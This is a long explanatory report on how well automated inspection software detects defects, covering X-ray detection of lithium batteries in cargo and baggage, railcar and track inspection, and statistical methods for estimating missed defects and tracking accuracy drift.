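A second image from another angle helps, because objects that overlap in one view may appear separate in the other. Computed tomography (CT) scanners combine measurements from many angles into a three-dimensional image, which software can examine slice by slice. However, EASA notes that CT scanners are generally slower and produce lower-resolution images with a lot of noise and streaks caused by metal. CT should reduce misses in cluttered bags, but it doesn't eliminate them.

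### The 2014 cargo study

The CAA hired Rapiscan to find out whether a cargo scanner already in use at Hong Kong's airport could detect lithium batteries automatically. Staff attached batteries to real cargo, mostly at Gatwick and Heathrow, and scanned it. Rapiscan also collected about 4,500 images of ordinary cargo from the three airports, to measure false alarms. It kept some of the images from its developers and used them for a final test. McLachlan attached the results:

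| Batteries | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Packs of lithium-metal cells, mostly C and D size | 74% |
| Single large batteries, such as one for an electric bike | 60% |
| Box of mixed laptop and power-tool batteries | 47% |
| Array of button cells | 46% |
| Box of phone batteries | 43% |

The software raised false alarms on 9% of the ordinary cargo.

Rapiscan's summary gives detection rates of over 70% for bulk packs of C and D cells and 40% to 60% for single batteries. The description "single batteries" is misleading, because only one of the four lower results was for single batteries and the others were for boxes or arrays. The lowest was for a box of phone batteries, which is close to what undeclared commercial shipments can contain. The company that repeatedly gave FedEx undeclared batteries, for example, was shipping phone batteries. The software missed about one in four of even the packs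 it detected best, but McLachlan concluded that software could detect bulk consignments "with a high degree of confidence".

Some of these misses resulted from the choice of threshold. At the most sensitive setting Rapiscan tried during development, the software detected 88% of the mixed boxes, far more than in the final test. But even the least sensitive of those settings raised false alarms on about 24% of cargo, and Rapiscan wanted no more than 10%. It kept the least sensitive setting and adjusted other parts of the software to reach that target.

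The prototype would probably have done worse in service, for several reasons. Rapiscan left out individual laptop and power-tool batteries because they were too small to detect in clutter. Staff couldn't put batteries inside the cargo, so they fixed them to the outside, where they may look different from batteries packed among other goods. They also scanned many of the same pallets repeatedly with different batteries attached. The final test used new images, but these came from the same airports and kinds of cargo as the developers' earlier images. The result shows that the software could handle more of the same cargo, but it might have done less well elsewhere.

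On the other hand, this was a prototype built in less than a year, and McLachlan compared it with existing automated equipment that detected no lithium batteries. In one small experiment, the software detected a pack of ten laptop batteries, although its developers had not used that type of battery to build it. The 9% false-alarm rate may overstate the true rate, because nobody knew what was in the ordinary cargo, and some of the Hong Kong shipments that set off alarms seemed to contain packs of batteries. If they did, Rapiscan counted correct detections as false alarms.

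### The airport trial of July 2024

Ten years later, Rapiscan led EASA's study of newer software for hold baggage. The software was meant to flag power banks, spare batteries and any battery above 100 watt-hours inside a device. In a first offline trial on 200 bags, it raised an alarm on 15% of them. False alarms occurred on 4.5% of all the bags, and about one bag in ten contained a lithium battery. Many of these batteries were permitted, such as those in electric toothbrushes, but the software still flagged them. It also flagged bottles of liquid, such as perfume.

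The live trial ran from 17 to 19 July 2024 at one airport that handles more than two million passengers a year. The airport used the software during the day on one of its two hold-baggage scanners. Twenty screeners took part, and the scanner processed 748 bags.

The software flagged batteries in 21% of the bags. There were more false alarms than in the offline test, which EASA attributed to developing the software on business travellers' bags and then using it on many more holidaymakers' bags. The explosives software was running too, so the screeners had to deal with both kinds of alarm:

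| | Without battery software | With battery software |
|---|---|---|
| Bags sent to the first human level | 11% | 32% |
| Share of those bags rejected and sent to the second human level | 12% | 27% |
| Share of all bags reaching the second human level | 1.3% | 8.7% |

The first two rows come from EASA, which describes them as a threefold increase and more than a doubling. The last row multiplies the two and shows that staff at the second human level had to look at six or seven times as many bags as usual, about 65 out of the 748 instead of about 10. An airport that planned for double the work at that level would be badly short of staff.

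Screeners spent about 23 seconds on a battery alarm, compared with 18.5 seconds on alarms outside the trial. The trial probably caused some of the difference, because researchers were talking to the screeners as they worked and decisions on explosives alarms slowed too. The screeners said that the software didn't interfere with their work and that they still dealt with explosives alarms first. However, EASA points out that their interviewer was a regulator who also checks the airport's compliance, so they may not have been completely frank.

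Screeners saw what looked like prohibited batteries in 10 bags, or 1.34% of the total. The software had flagged about 155 bags for batteries, roughly 15 for every bag the screeners suspected. Most of the other alarms probably came from permitted batteries or from harmless objects that resembled them. Part of the difficulty is that the rules depend on a battery's capacity and on whether it is inside a device, and an image may not show either clearly.

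Those 10 bags are suspected cases, and staff didn't search most of them during the trial. Staff opened a bag only if screeners at both human levels had rejected it, and the researchers saw just one bag go through the whole process. The researchers counted every battery alarm that a screener cleared as a false alarm by the software, so if a screener had wrongly cleared a prohibited battery, nobody would have known about the mistake.

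Misses were even harder to find. The scanner cleared 509 bags without any alarm, and nobody opened them to check for batteries, so any battery the software missed in them would have gone unnoticed. The one suspected miss was in a very cluttered bag, where a screener noticed a possible prohibited battery that the software had not flagged. The screener was probably looking at the image only because something else had set off an alarm. Staff sent the bag for a search, but the researchers never confirmed what was in it.

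The software may also have missed batteries in devices. EASA's September 2024 results report says that laptops and similar devices in hold bags didn't set off the battery alarm, while the final report in December says that they didn't always set it off. Passengers are usually allowed to pack laptops in hold bags, so these weren't necessarily safety failures. But most laptops contain lithium batteries, so the software was probably missing some large batteries even though it flagged toothbrushes.

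EASA notes that the 1.34% is close to the 1.1% that another airport found when it opened 1,000 bags, but 10 bags are too few to conclude from this that the software missed very little. If 20 of the 748 bags had contained prohibited batteries and the software had led screeners to half of them, the trial would still have reported 1.34%, while the real figure would have been 2.7%. Rates of 2.7% at one airport and 1.1% at another would not be surprising, particularly if one of the samples came from the summer holidays.

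The trial supports the conclusion that the software can detect some prohibited batteries in live operation and that screeners can work with its alarms. EASA went further and concluded that the software performed well enough to detect them, though it acknowledges that it had no data on false negatives. It recommends further research on false negatives, possibly with known test batteries in a controlled setting, and trials at airports of different sizes. It advises against making the software compulsory before there is more evidence.

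Some of that evidence may already exist. The September report says the trial images will be reviewed to learn more about detection accuracy, but by December the wording had changed to "could be reviewed". At 23 seconds an image, a screener could review all 509 cleared bags in a little over three hours. This wouldn't find every miss, because some batteries are hard for people to see too, but it would give a first estimate.

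### Makers' claims, training data and test standards

A newer type of software recognises prohibited items mainly by shape. The Swiss research centre CASRA studied the products on the market for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), part of a project funded by Switzerland's aviation regulator. According to EASA's summary, the makers told CASRA that detection rates were above 80% for almost every type of item, and often above 90%, with average false-alarm rates below 5%. Most of the products detect weapons, and some can also detect power banks.

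These rates are much better than those of the 2014 prototype, and some of the improvement is probably real. But each maker tested its product on its own set of items, so the figures aren't comparable with each other or with the cargo study. A product could easily score 90% on power banks in tidy bags and do much worse on a crowded suitcase. EASA treats the figures as rough estimates and says strongly overlapping objects can reduce the software's performance.

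*AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (EU Global Threats programme, 2026) summarises an EU-funded study, released in February 2026, of weapons-detection software for the scanners that baggage and fast-parcel operators use. It reports that makers claim a great deal for their products, but that these claims have been difficult to verify independently. The study identifies a shortage of training images as the main obstacle to faster progress. Weapon parts appear rarely in real baggage, so developers have to spend time and money creating examples.

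Software that detects lithium batteries shouldn't have quite the same problem, because the batteries are common. In EASA's offline test, about one bag in ten contained one. Pictures of undeclared commercial shipments are probably much scarcer, since a carrier learns what is in such a parcel only if someone opens it or it catches fire. Developers can make test parcels, but may not pack them the way real senders do. Similarly, defects that railway staff make for tests may not match real ones.

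The EU study recommends a large shared library of X-ray images for training and testing. A laboratory could then compare products by running them all on the same images. It would need to withhold some images from the makers, or their software could score well because it had already trained on them. The library would also become outdated if it never changed. The study warns that tests and certification have to keep up as weapons change, and the same applies to batteries, since manufacturers keep putting them into new products.

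Progress towards a common test for battery detection has been slow. In 2014 McLachlan proposed a performance standard for all scanner manufacturers to aim for. In 2022 IATA, the airlines' trade association, was still asking governments for global screening standards, and EASA's final report at the end of 2024 treats a technical standard as still to be developed. Without one, a carrier that buys battery-detection software has to rely on the maker's figures or run its own test.

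### Parcels and their paperwork

EASA's trial covered passengers' bags, so its results may not apply to parcels. A parcel often contains fewer kinds of objects than a suitcase, which should make a battery easier to pick out. But a miss could do more harm, because a parcel can hold a whole box of batteries and a fire in one can spread to the rest. The 2014 study used pallets and other large cargo, but its box of phone batteries is probably more like a dangerous parcel than anything in EASA's trial.

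Passengers often don't know the rules or don't realise that a device contains a lithium battery. In cargo, according to McLachlan, most lithium-battery incidents and fires involved consignments that the sender hadn't declared or marked as dangerous goods. Some of these senders, however, had deliberately given a false description on the air waybill, the document that accompanies air cargo. McLachlan also expected the ban on lithium-metal shipments to backfire, because some shippers who had followed the rules might stop declaring their batteries so that they could keep using passenger flights.

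Cargo is easier to screen than baggage in one respect, because the sender has to describe the contents. Software can search those descriptions at booking, before anyone has handled the goods. It might flag a vague description, a product that usually contains a battery, or a sender with a history of undeclared shipments, but it could miss a false description that is plausible. An X-ray scanner may show a battery but not whether the sender declared it.

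The two checks are therefore more useful together. If a parcel's paperwork correctly lists lithium batteries, the carrier should expect a battery alarm, and staff need only check that the shipment follows the rules. The same alarm on a parcel described as clothing is a good reason to open it. Comparing the alarm with the description would let a carrier concentrate on parcels where the two don't match, which matters if most battery alarms come from properly declared goods.

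Using both checks should also reduce misses. Suppose 100 parcels each contain an undeclared box of phone batteries. At the 2014 detection rate, X-ray software would find 43. If a document search found 30% of all such parcels (an invented figure), including 30% of those the scanner missed, it would add about 17, for a total of 60. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to find the same parcels. It could be larger if the document search was good at finding shipments whose X-ray images are cluttered, such as mixed electronics.

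Documents are less useful for measuring how well a scanner performs. After the 2014 study, Rapiscan recommended collecting cargo manifests along with the images to check which alarms were false. A manifest would identify the declared batteries that the study had wrongly counted as false alarms. But if the software flags a shipment with no batteries on its manifest, the alarm could be false or the sender could have failed to declare the batteries, and someone has to open the box to find out.

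## How can misses be counted when they leave no record?

An operator can count misses only by examining items that the software cleared or by putting known defects through the system. Random checks of cleared items are the most trustworthy method, but they take tens of thousands of inspections when defects are rare. A test with known defects needs perhaps 60 to 100 of them, but the result applies only to similar defects. Operators can also compare the software's results with an independent inspection of the same items, or review old images after a part fails.

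### What the alerts leave out

In the earlier example of 100,000 items, following up every alert would confirm 95 defects but would not show how many of the 97,907 cleared items are defective. The detection rate would be 95% if 5 of them were defective and 50% if 95 were, but the operator's records would be the same in both cases. This problem is called *selective verification*, in which staff check only the items that the software has flagged. In EASA's airport trial, for example, nobody opened the 509 bags that the scanner had cleared.

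The most direct way to count misses is to inspect everything again. The Federal Railroad Administration came close to this in its track study, and its consultant needed two days at each site to verify 11 to 13 miles of track. The study still counted defective track as sound if everyone, including the consultant, overlooked the defect, so the true miss rates may be higher than reported.

### Random checks of cleared items

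A cheaper approach is to re-inspect a random sample of the cleared items. Every cleared item needs the same chance of selection, and the inspector should check each sampled item as carefully as if the software had not cleared it. The share of defective items in the sample then estimates the share among all cleared items.

When defects are rare, most samples contain none. If 5 of 97,907 items are defective, a random sample of 1,000 will include none of them about 95% of the time.

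A sample with no defects still sets an upper limit on how many there could be. If a share p of the cleared items is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After finding n sound items and no defective ones, the operator can therefore put the share of defective items at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true share were higher than that, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty.

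This table applies the rule to the example, in which the software found 95 defects. The last column assumes that staff spend 23 seconds checking each image, the pace of the screeners in EASA's trial.

| Cleared items checked, none defective | Upper limit on defective share | Most defects the software could have missed | Lowest detection rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | about 294 | 24% | 6 hours |
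| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 29 | 76% | 64 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 91% | 192 hours |

A company could truthfully report that it had checked 1,000 items its software had cleared and found nothing wrong, even if the software was missing three-quarters of the defects.

Even 30,000 checks may not be enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. The true share in the example is about half that, but a sample of 30,000 would still have an 84% chance of including at least one of the five missed defects. One defect in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 47,000 checks to support the same claim. A busy railway or parcel carrier could spread the checks over several months if the software and traffic stayed much the same.

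The people doing the checks also miss defects. If they find 70% of the defects in front of them, 30,000 checks will find only about as many as 21,000 perfect checks would. Looking at the same image again won't reveal a bolt behind a ladder or a battery hidden in clutter. To find these, someone has to walk up to the railcar or open the parcel, which takes much longer than 23 seconds.

Operators can find more misses per hour by concentrating on items that scored just below the alert threshold. In the earlier table of invented settings, moving from the middle threshold to the low one flagged about 8,000 more items and caught 4 of the 5 defects missed at the middle threshold. Checking those 8,000 items would find the same 4 defects, while checking 8,000 cleared items at random would find 0.4 on average.

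But the fifth defect may score as low as a sound item, perhaps because the camera couldn't see it. The operator can't estimate how many such defects exist from the near-threshold checks, so it also needs a random sample of the remaining 90,000 or so items. If staff check 1,000 of those, each defect they find represents about 90, and counting it as only one when adding it to the near-threshold finds would make the total much too low.

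The same problem arises with programs that search the records of AI tests for flaws in the tests. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 100 known flaws for a useful estimate of the detection rate, and notes that collecting them by random sampling is laborious when flaws are rare. With 100 known defects and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. But if only 1 in 1,000 items has a defect, finding 100 defects would mean fully inspecting about 100,000 items.

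### Tests with known defects

In a seeded test, staff deliberately create defects and check whether the system raises an alert. For example, they might remove a bolt from a railcar or put a battery in a test parcel.

The arithmetic resembles the 3/n rule, but n now counts defects rather than cleared items. If a system misses 5% of defects, its chance of finding all of 59 independent test defects is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A system that does find all 59 therefore has a miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. The numbers grow if the system misses any:

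| Miss rate to show, at 95% confidence | Test defects needed if it misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A test that allows no misses will often fail a good system. A system with a true miss rate of 1% finds all 59 defects only about 55% of the time. If the operator uses 93 defects and allows one miss, the same system passes about 76% of the time. The operator should choose the number of defects and allowed misses before testing starts, because a tester who keeps adding defects until the result looks good can eventually pass a bad system.

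A large test can still contain too few real events to estimate the miss rate precisely. *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) describes software that looks for a rare event in force spectroscopy, a laboratory technique that measures forces on single molecules. Only 13 of the 970 test recordings contained the event, and the software found 12 of them. That is a detection rate of 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to nearly 100%. The other 957 recordings helped measure false alarms but not misses.

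The trials must also be independent. Running the same missing bolt past the cameras 59 times, much as testers did near Pueblo, tests only one defect. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Five people each looked for 105 simulated weld cracks in X-ray images twice, which gave 1,050 results. By the paper's estimates, differences between the cracks account for about 91% of the variation in how deep a crack had to be before someone noticed it, and differences between the people account for most of the rest. Someone who missed a crack the first time was therefore likely to miss it again, so the 1,050 results hold far less information than single looks at 1,050 different cracks would.

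Even a large and varied set of test defects can be too easy to detect. Xia and colleagues note that turning a tight crack by a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can make it disappear from the image. If a tester happened to make only cracks that lined up with the beam, the detection rate would be very high but nearly useless as a guide to performance in service. Removing bolts only where the camera has a clear view would cause the same problem. Test defects should roughly match the mix of types, positions and lighting found in service, with extra examples of the types that would do the most harm.

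Realistic defects cost money to make. The Federal Railroad Administration paid for a 500-foot section of test track near Pueblo where staff can use shims to move the rails out of position by known amounts. This should be a good way to test a track geometry measurement system, but it won't help with rotten ties or washed-out stone. When tests use live traffic, staff must also recover every test object before a parcel flies or a railcar goes back into service.

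Simulating defects is cheaper than staging them on a train. The weld study simulated its cracks with a computer model of the X-ray process, which agreed with real measurements to within about 2% in one validation. A railway could similarly edit hundreds of real portal photographs to show a missing bolt. That would test the software on many more positions than staff could arrange physically, but it would not test the cameras or the lights. Simulated defects may also look too neat. The cracks in the weld study were simple notches, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that real cracks from ageing are more irregular.

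People designing a seeded test can't include a kind of defect they haven't thought of, and spending more money won't fix this. This is the best reason for an operator with a good set of seeded tests to keep doing some random checks.

### Guidance from the nuclear industry

The most detailed guidance on such tests comes from the nuclear industry, which uses non-destructive testing to look for flaws in a part without damaging it. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), sets out how to test the software.

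ENIQ recommends a blind trial on data that the developers have never seen. This guards against *overfitting*, in which software does well on the examples used to build it and badly on new ones. The developers must freeze the software before the trial, because any later learning would change the program that was tested. The trial should include flaws that are especially difficult for the software, which may not be the ones that people find difficult. A flaw that an inspector would recognise at once can be hard for software to detect if its training data contained few examples. ENIQ also suggests adding some flaws smaller than the system is required to find, to see how much margin it has.

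The document calls for testing even when people still examine all the data, because the software's results may influence them. If people examine only the areas the software flags (called triage here), ENIQ says the software has taken over responsibility for everything else. The test should then focus on whether the software finds the flaws.

More recent guidance builds on this approach. ENIQ (2025) covers how to adapt the network's general method to non-nuclear applications, and ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) adds the machine-learning document to its list of recommended practices. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* advises industries such as shipping and offshore energy, and leaves responsibility for the inspection with qualified people. Blind trials, unseen data and frozen software would also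 suit railcar portals and parcel scanners, although these documents are not specific to either. A railway or carrier would still have to choose its own list of defects and an acceptable miss rate.

### Detection by size of defect

A single detection rate hides the fact that large defects are usually easier to find than small ones. Engineers in non-destructive testing therefore use a *probability-of-detection curve*, which gives the chance of finding a defect of each size. They test defects of many sizes, record each one as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve to the results. A common form is

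ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(a)

where a is the size of the defect and p is the probability of finding it. The test results determine β₀ and β₁, and a larger β₁ means that detection improves faster with size.

Engineers often summarise the curve with two defect sizes. The first, a₉₀, is the size at which the estimated probability of detection reaches 90%. The second, a₉₀/₉₅, is the upper 95% confidence limit on a₉₀, so it is larger than a₉₀, and a test with few defects raises it. An engineer who needs to be confident of finding 90% of the cracks of a given size should compare that size with a₉₀/₉₅. According to Xia and colleagues, hit-or-miss studies typically use 60 or more flaws.

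Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted such a curve to a program that finds cracks in ordinary photographs, which is close to what a portal does. They tested it on 239 photographs in which the length of the crack was known, and compared it with two existing curves for human inspectors. One comes from a study of bridge inspectors in the United States and the other from a recommended practice for offshore structures. The percentages below follow from the three published formulas:

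| Crack length | Software | Inspectors, US bridge study | Inspectors, offshore guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 300 mm | 95% | over 99% | 88% |

The software's a₉₀ is about 117 mm. It appears to do better than the inspectors on short cracks, while the US inspectors do better on long ones. However, that study had no cracks longer than about 137 mm, and the last figure is an extrapolation.

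The comparison probably overstates the software's performance. The crack lengths came from marks that inspectors had made on the bridges, so inspectors had already found every crack in the test. The test could not include the cracks they had overlooked, which may be the hardest to see. An operator who tests new software on old confirmed defects will introduce the same bias.

False alarms also complicate the comparison. Kompanets and colleagues set a very low threshold, at which the software raised false alarms in 20% of the images. They argue that a person can easily dismiss these, which may be true on a bridge. At a thousand photographs per railcar, the same rate would produce false alarms in about 200 images per car. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), a paper on sensors that monitor structures for damage, says that detection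 curves are comparable only when the false-alarm rates are equal. Kompanets and colleagues did not match the software's rate to the inspectors'.

They fitted a second curve that includes image resolution, measured in pixels per millimetre. For a 50 mm crack, it gives a detection rate of 32% at half a pixel per millimetre, 76% at 3 pixels and 95% at 17. A seeded test with sharp photographs from a clean camera could therefore greatly overstate how many defects the same software finds in service.

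An overall miss rate depends on both the curve and the sizes of the defects that actually occur. In simulations by Kompanets and colleagues, the software missed 17% to 23% of the total length of cracks when the average crack was 37 mm long, but only 3% to 4% when the average was 372 mm. To calculate one rate for its wheels, a railway has to estimate how many short and long cracks are in traffic, but its own records will contain too few of the short ones.

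Some defects, such as a missing bolt, have no obvious size. For batteries, a tester could use the capacity or the number of cells in the box, and add the amount of clutter as a second variable, just as the bridge study added resolution.

### Estimates from the alerts

Once a seeded test has measured the detection rate r, the operator can estimate the number of misses without checking any more cleared items:

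misses = confirmed defects × (1 − r)/r

Dividing 95 confirmed defects by a detection rate of 95% gives an estimated 100 defects, of which 5 were missed. If the rate is really 70%, the estimate rises to about 136 defects, of which about 41 were missed. *SCARCE* (2026), which describes a method for estimating how often rare failures happen, makes the same correction and warns that it is exact only if the detection rate in service equals the rate on the labelled examples. If the labelled defects were easier to find than those in service, the estimate of misses will be too low.

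There are also methods that don't require anyone to follow up the alerts. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which looks for unreported collisions with animals in crash records, describes one that corrects the number of alerts for the software's known error rates:

prevalence = (alert rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 100,000-item example, the alert rate is 2.093%, so the formula gives (2.093 − 2)/(95 − 2), which is the correct prevalence of 0.1%. If the operator puts the false-alarm rate at 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%, and at 2.1% it becomes negative. The crash-data paper describes the method as reliable even for rare cases, but that is hard to believe at 1 in 1,000, where nearly every alert is false and a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. Railways and carriers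 follow up their alerts anyway, so they are better off starting from the confirmed defects.

Both calculations convert a detection rate into a number of misses, so they still need a separate test to measure that rate.

### Two independent inspections

If a person and a machine inspect the same items without seeing each other's results, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the machine finds 80 defects, the person finds 70, and 56 of these are the same. The person caught 56 of the machine's 80, or 70%. If the person also caught 70% of all defects, there were about 100 in total. The two found 94 between them, so both missed about 6.

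The machine found 56 of the person's 70 defects, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the defects, its own 80 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

estimated total = machine's finds × person's finds/found by both = 80 × 70/56 = 100

| | Person found | Person missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine found | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Machine missed | 14 | 6 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Together they found 94 different defects, so about 6 were missed by both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

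The method is attractive because nobody has to create defects or know the right answer beforehand, and the human inspection may already be routine. A railway that uses a portal as an added check could start immediately, as long as inspectors examine some trains before they see the alerts. It can no longer use the method once inspectors look only at flagged cars.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that defects the person misses are no harder for the machine to find than any others. If another 40 defects lie where neither the cameras nor the inspector can see them, the machine still finds 80, the person finds 70, and 56 defects appear on both lists, so the estimate remains 100. The true total is 140, and the machine's real detection rate is 57% instead of 80%. Nothing in the two lists would reveal the mistake. Dirt, poor light and awkward positions affect both people and cameras,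 so estimates for railcars will usually be too low.

The formula can instead overestimate the number of defects if the two inspections are good at finding different ones. If the machine and the person had only 50 finds in common, the formula would give 112 defects, even if there were only 100 and the two had found them all between them. A TGMS and a track inspector might come close to this, since they tend to find different faults.

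*Estimating the completeness of the QUBRICS Survey* (2026) uses a similar method in astronomy. It tests two programs that select likely quasars, which are very bright and distant objects, against quasars identified from a satellite's data. One program had selected 89% of the satellite's quasars and the other 66%. These are the programs' true detection rates only if the satellite's quasars are a random sample of all those in the data. If the satellite and the programs both mostly pick up bright quasars, the rates will be too high.

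Small numbers and false alarms can also distort the estimate. If the machine finds 80 defects, the person finds 70 and 56 are on both lists, chance alone puts the total anywhere from about 94 to 106. If the machine had found 8 defects and the person 7, the estimate would be about 9 if they had six in common and 14 if they had four. Staff also have to confirm the defects on both lists, because ten false alarms on the person's list would raise the estimate from 100 to 114.

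A person who reviews only the machine's alerts can't catch the defects it missed, because they never see what it cleared. In the track study, the Federal Railroad Administration had expected human editing of the TGMS reports to improve detection, since two looks at the same information could in theory make it 44% more sensitive. But the edited system was no more sensitive overall than the inspectors, and the researchers suggested that editing was not equivalent to a second look.

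### Tracing failures back to old images

When a part breaks in service, the operator can look for the defect in images from the railcar's earlier passes and find out how the system missed it. Each possible cause needs a different fix. The camera may not have captured the part, or the defect may have been visible but outside the conditions that the software checks for. The software may also have given it a score just below the threshold, or raised an alert that a reviewer dismissed.

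The inspector reviewing the images should not know which one contains the defect. Someone who has seen the broken wheel will probably see a faint line as a crack, even if nobody could have recognised it as one at the time. A fairer test is to mix the image with similar ones of sound wheels and ask the inspector to examine them all.

Accidents are a poor main measure of misses because most missed defects don't cause one. Suppose that one missed defect in 1,000 leads to an accident. A portal that misses 50 defects a year would then allow an accident about every 20 years, and one that misses 500 would allow one about every two years. Even the second portal would have a 61% chance of no accidents in a given year. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30 years without an accident to show that accidents happen less than once in ten years. The railway would replace the software many times before then,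 and any accident that provided evidence would already have done the harm that the inspection was meant to prevent.

Ordinary repairs provide much more evidence. When a mechanic finds a missing bolt during scheduled work, staff can check whether the portal had flagged it. If the portal had flagged 40 of the 50 defects found this way, that suggests a detection rate of 80%. The count should exclude cars sent to the workshop because of an alert, since including them would inflate the rate.

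When the portal finds a defect, staff can also check its images from earlier passes. If a bolt was already missing on the three previous passes, the software failed to flag it three times. This check takes little work and shows how long defects stay in traffic before the portal finds them, though it leaves out any that the portal never finds. Parcel carriers could likewise review a package's X-ray image when staff later discover undeclared batteries inside.

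All of this depends on keeping images of the items the software cleared. A portal that scans 20 trains a day, at up to 500 gigabytes per train, could produce 10 terabytes daily, so railways may be tempted to save only the images with alerts. But a crack may take months to grow into a failure, and a railway that deletes its cleared images after a week can't go back and check whether the software missed the crack earlier.

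## Why does accuracy change after installation, and how is that noticed?

A detection rate measured in an installation test holds only while the traffic, images, software and definition of a defect stay much the same. In experiments, a new scanner or different lighting has reduced detection programs' scores by between almost nothing and about a third. Operators can easily overlook such a loss because defects are rare, so the number of alerts hardly changes when the software starts missing more of them. Regular tests with known defects reveal the loss most directly, while image checks and repair records help to find the cause.

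### What can change

*Drift* is a change after installation that alters the system's accuracy. Railways and parcel carriers can both expect it from several sources:

| What changes | Railway example | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A new car design puts a step in front of the axle caps | Toys arrive with a new shape of battery |
| Images | Lamps grow dim, or snow covers a lens | A detector ages, or the carrier buys a different scanner |
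| Prevalence | A supplier delivers a batch of flawed wheels | More people send electronics before Christmas |
| Rules | The railway starts treating two missing bolts as critical instead of three | Regulators ban a battery that carriers used to accept |
| Software | An update stops reporting bolts that the camera can't see | An update raises the threshold to reduce false alarms |

New types of prohibited item are a particular problem for X-ray software, because it can't learn to recognise a type that is missing from its training examples. *XSeg* (2026), which introduces a large collection of X-ray security images, notes that existing collections cover fewer than 21 types, while the regulations keep expanding.

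A change in how common defects are can change the number missed, even if the detection rate stays the same. If the number of flawed wheels in traffic rises tenfold, a portal that still detects 95% of them will miss ten times as many.

Software can become inaccurate when a rule changes, even if the images stay the same. If a railway lowers its limit for a critical defect from three missing bolts to two, software that still applies the old limit will put some cars in the wrong tier, even if it counts the bolts perfectly. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in medicine. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, they reported that programs that diagnosed disease from X-rays often did poorly on other collections of images, and traced this to differences in the labels rather than the images.

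Updates can also cause drift, even when they are meant as improvements. On the CSX line, KLD changed how its software treated covered bolts, which reduced false alarms but may have caused it to miss some defects. Updates to other parts of the equipment can cause drift too. If a scanner's maker changes how the machine processes images, the battery software receives different pictures even though the software hasn't changed.

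Dirt builds up over weeks, while a new rule or an update takes effect immediately. A dated log of updates, lamp replacements and rule changes makes it much easier for an operator to explain a sudden change in the results.

### Business bags and holiday bags

Inspection software can raise more false alarms when the items it scans differ from those used to develop it. EASA attributes the extra false alarms in its live airport trial to training images that showed mostly business travellers' bags rather than holidaymakers'. It recommends tuning the software on a wider set of bags.

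This explanation is plausible, since holidaymakers and business travellers pack different items. But the offline and live false-alarm rates don't measure quite the same thing. An alarm on a permitted battery seems to have counted as correct in the offline test, and as false in the live trial if a screener cleared the bag.

The total alarm rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which alarms were false. It rose from 15% of 200 bags to 21% of 748. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence that the software behaved differently on the airport's bags. An airport could test the explanation by comparing alarm rates on business and holiday flights.

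EASA acknowledges that three days of testing at one airport can't account for seasonal changes in who is travelling. An airport that tested the software in February might get a very different result in July.

### A different scanner

Researchers usually score programs that find objects in X-ray images by *mean average precision* (mAP). They lower the threshold for an alert in steps and record what share of the alerts are real as the program finds more of the objects. They average these shares for each type of object, then across types. A perfect program scores 100. A lower score means more misses, more false alarms or both, so the score isn't a detection rate.

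The clearest way to measure the effect of a new scanner is to test a program on images from one machine, first after training it on that machine's images and then after training it on another's. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) did this in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, using baggage scanners from Smiths Detection and Nuctech. *OneFocus* (2026) reports a similar test of the program STING-BEE, though the two image collections probably differ in more than the scanner.

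Medical researchers have trained a program on images from one maker's machine and then tested it on images from other makers' machines. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) gives results for chest X-rays as an AUC, the chance that the program scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Program and task | Measure | Familiar scanner or collection | Unfamiliar one | Loss |
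|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, guns and knives | mAP | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| RetinaNet, guns and knives | mAP | 81 | 76 | 5 |
| STING-BEE, prohibited items | mAP | 46.5 | 38.8 | 7.7 |
| Chest X-rays, one maker's images | AUC | 89.8% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| Chest X-rays, another maker's images | AUC | 91.7% | 80.1% | 11.6 |

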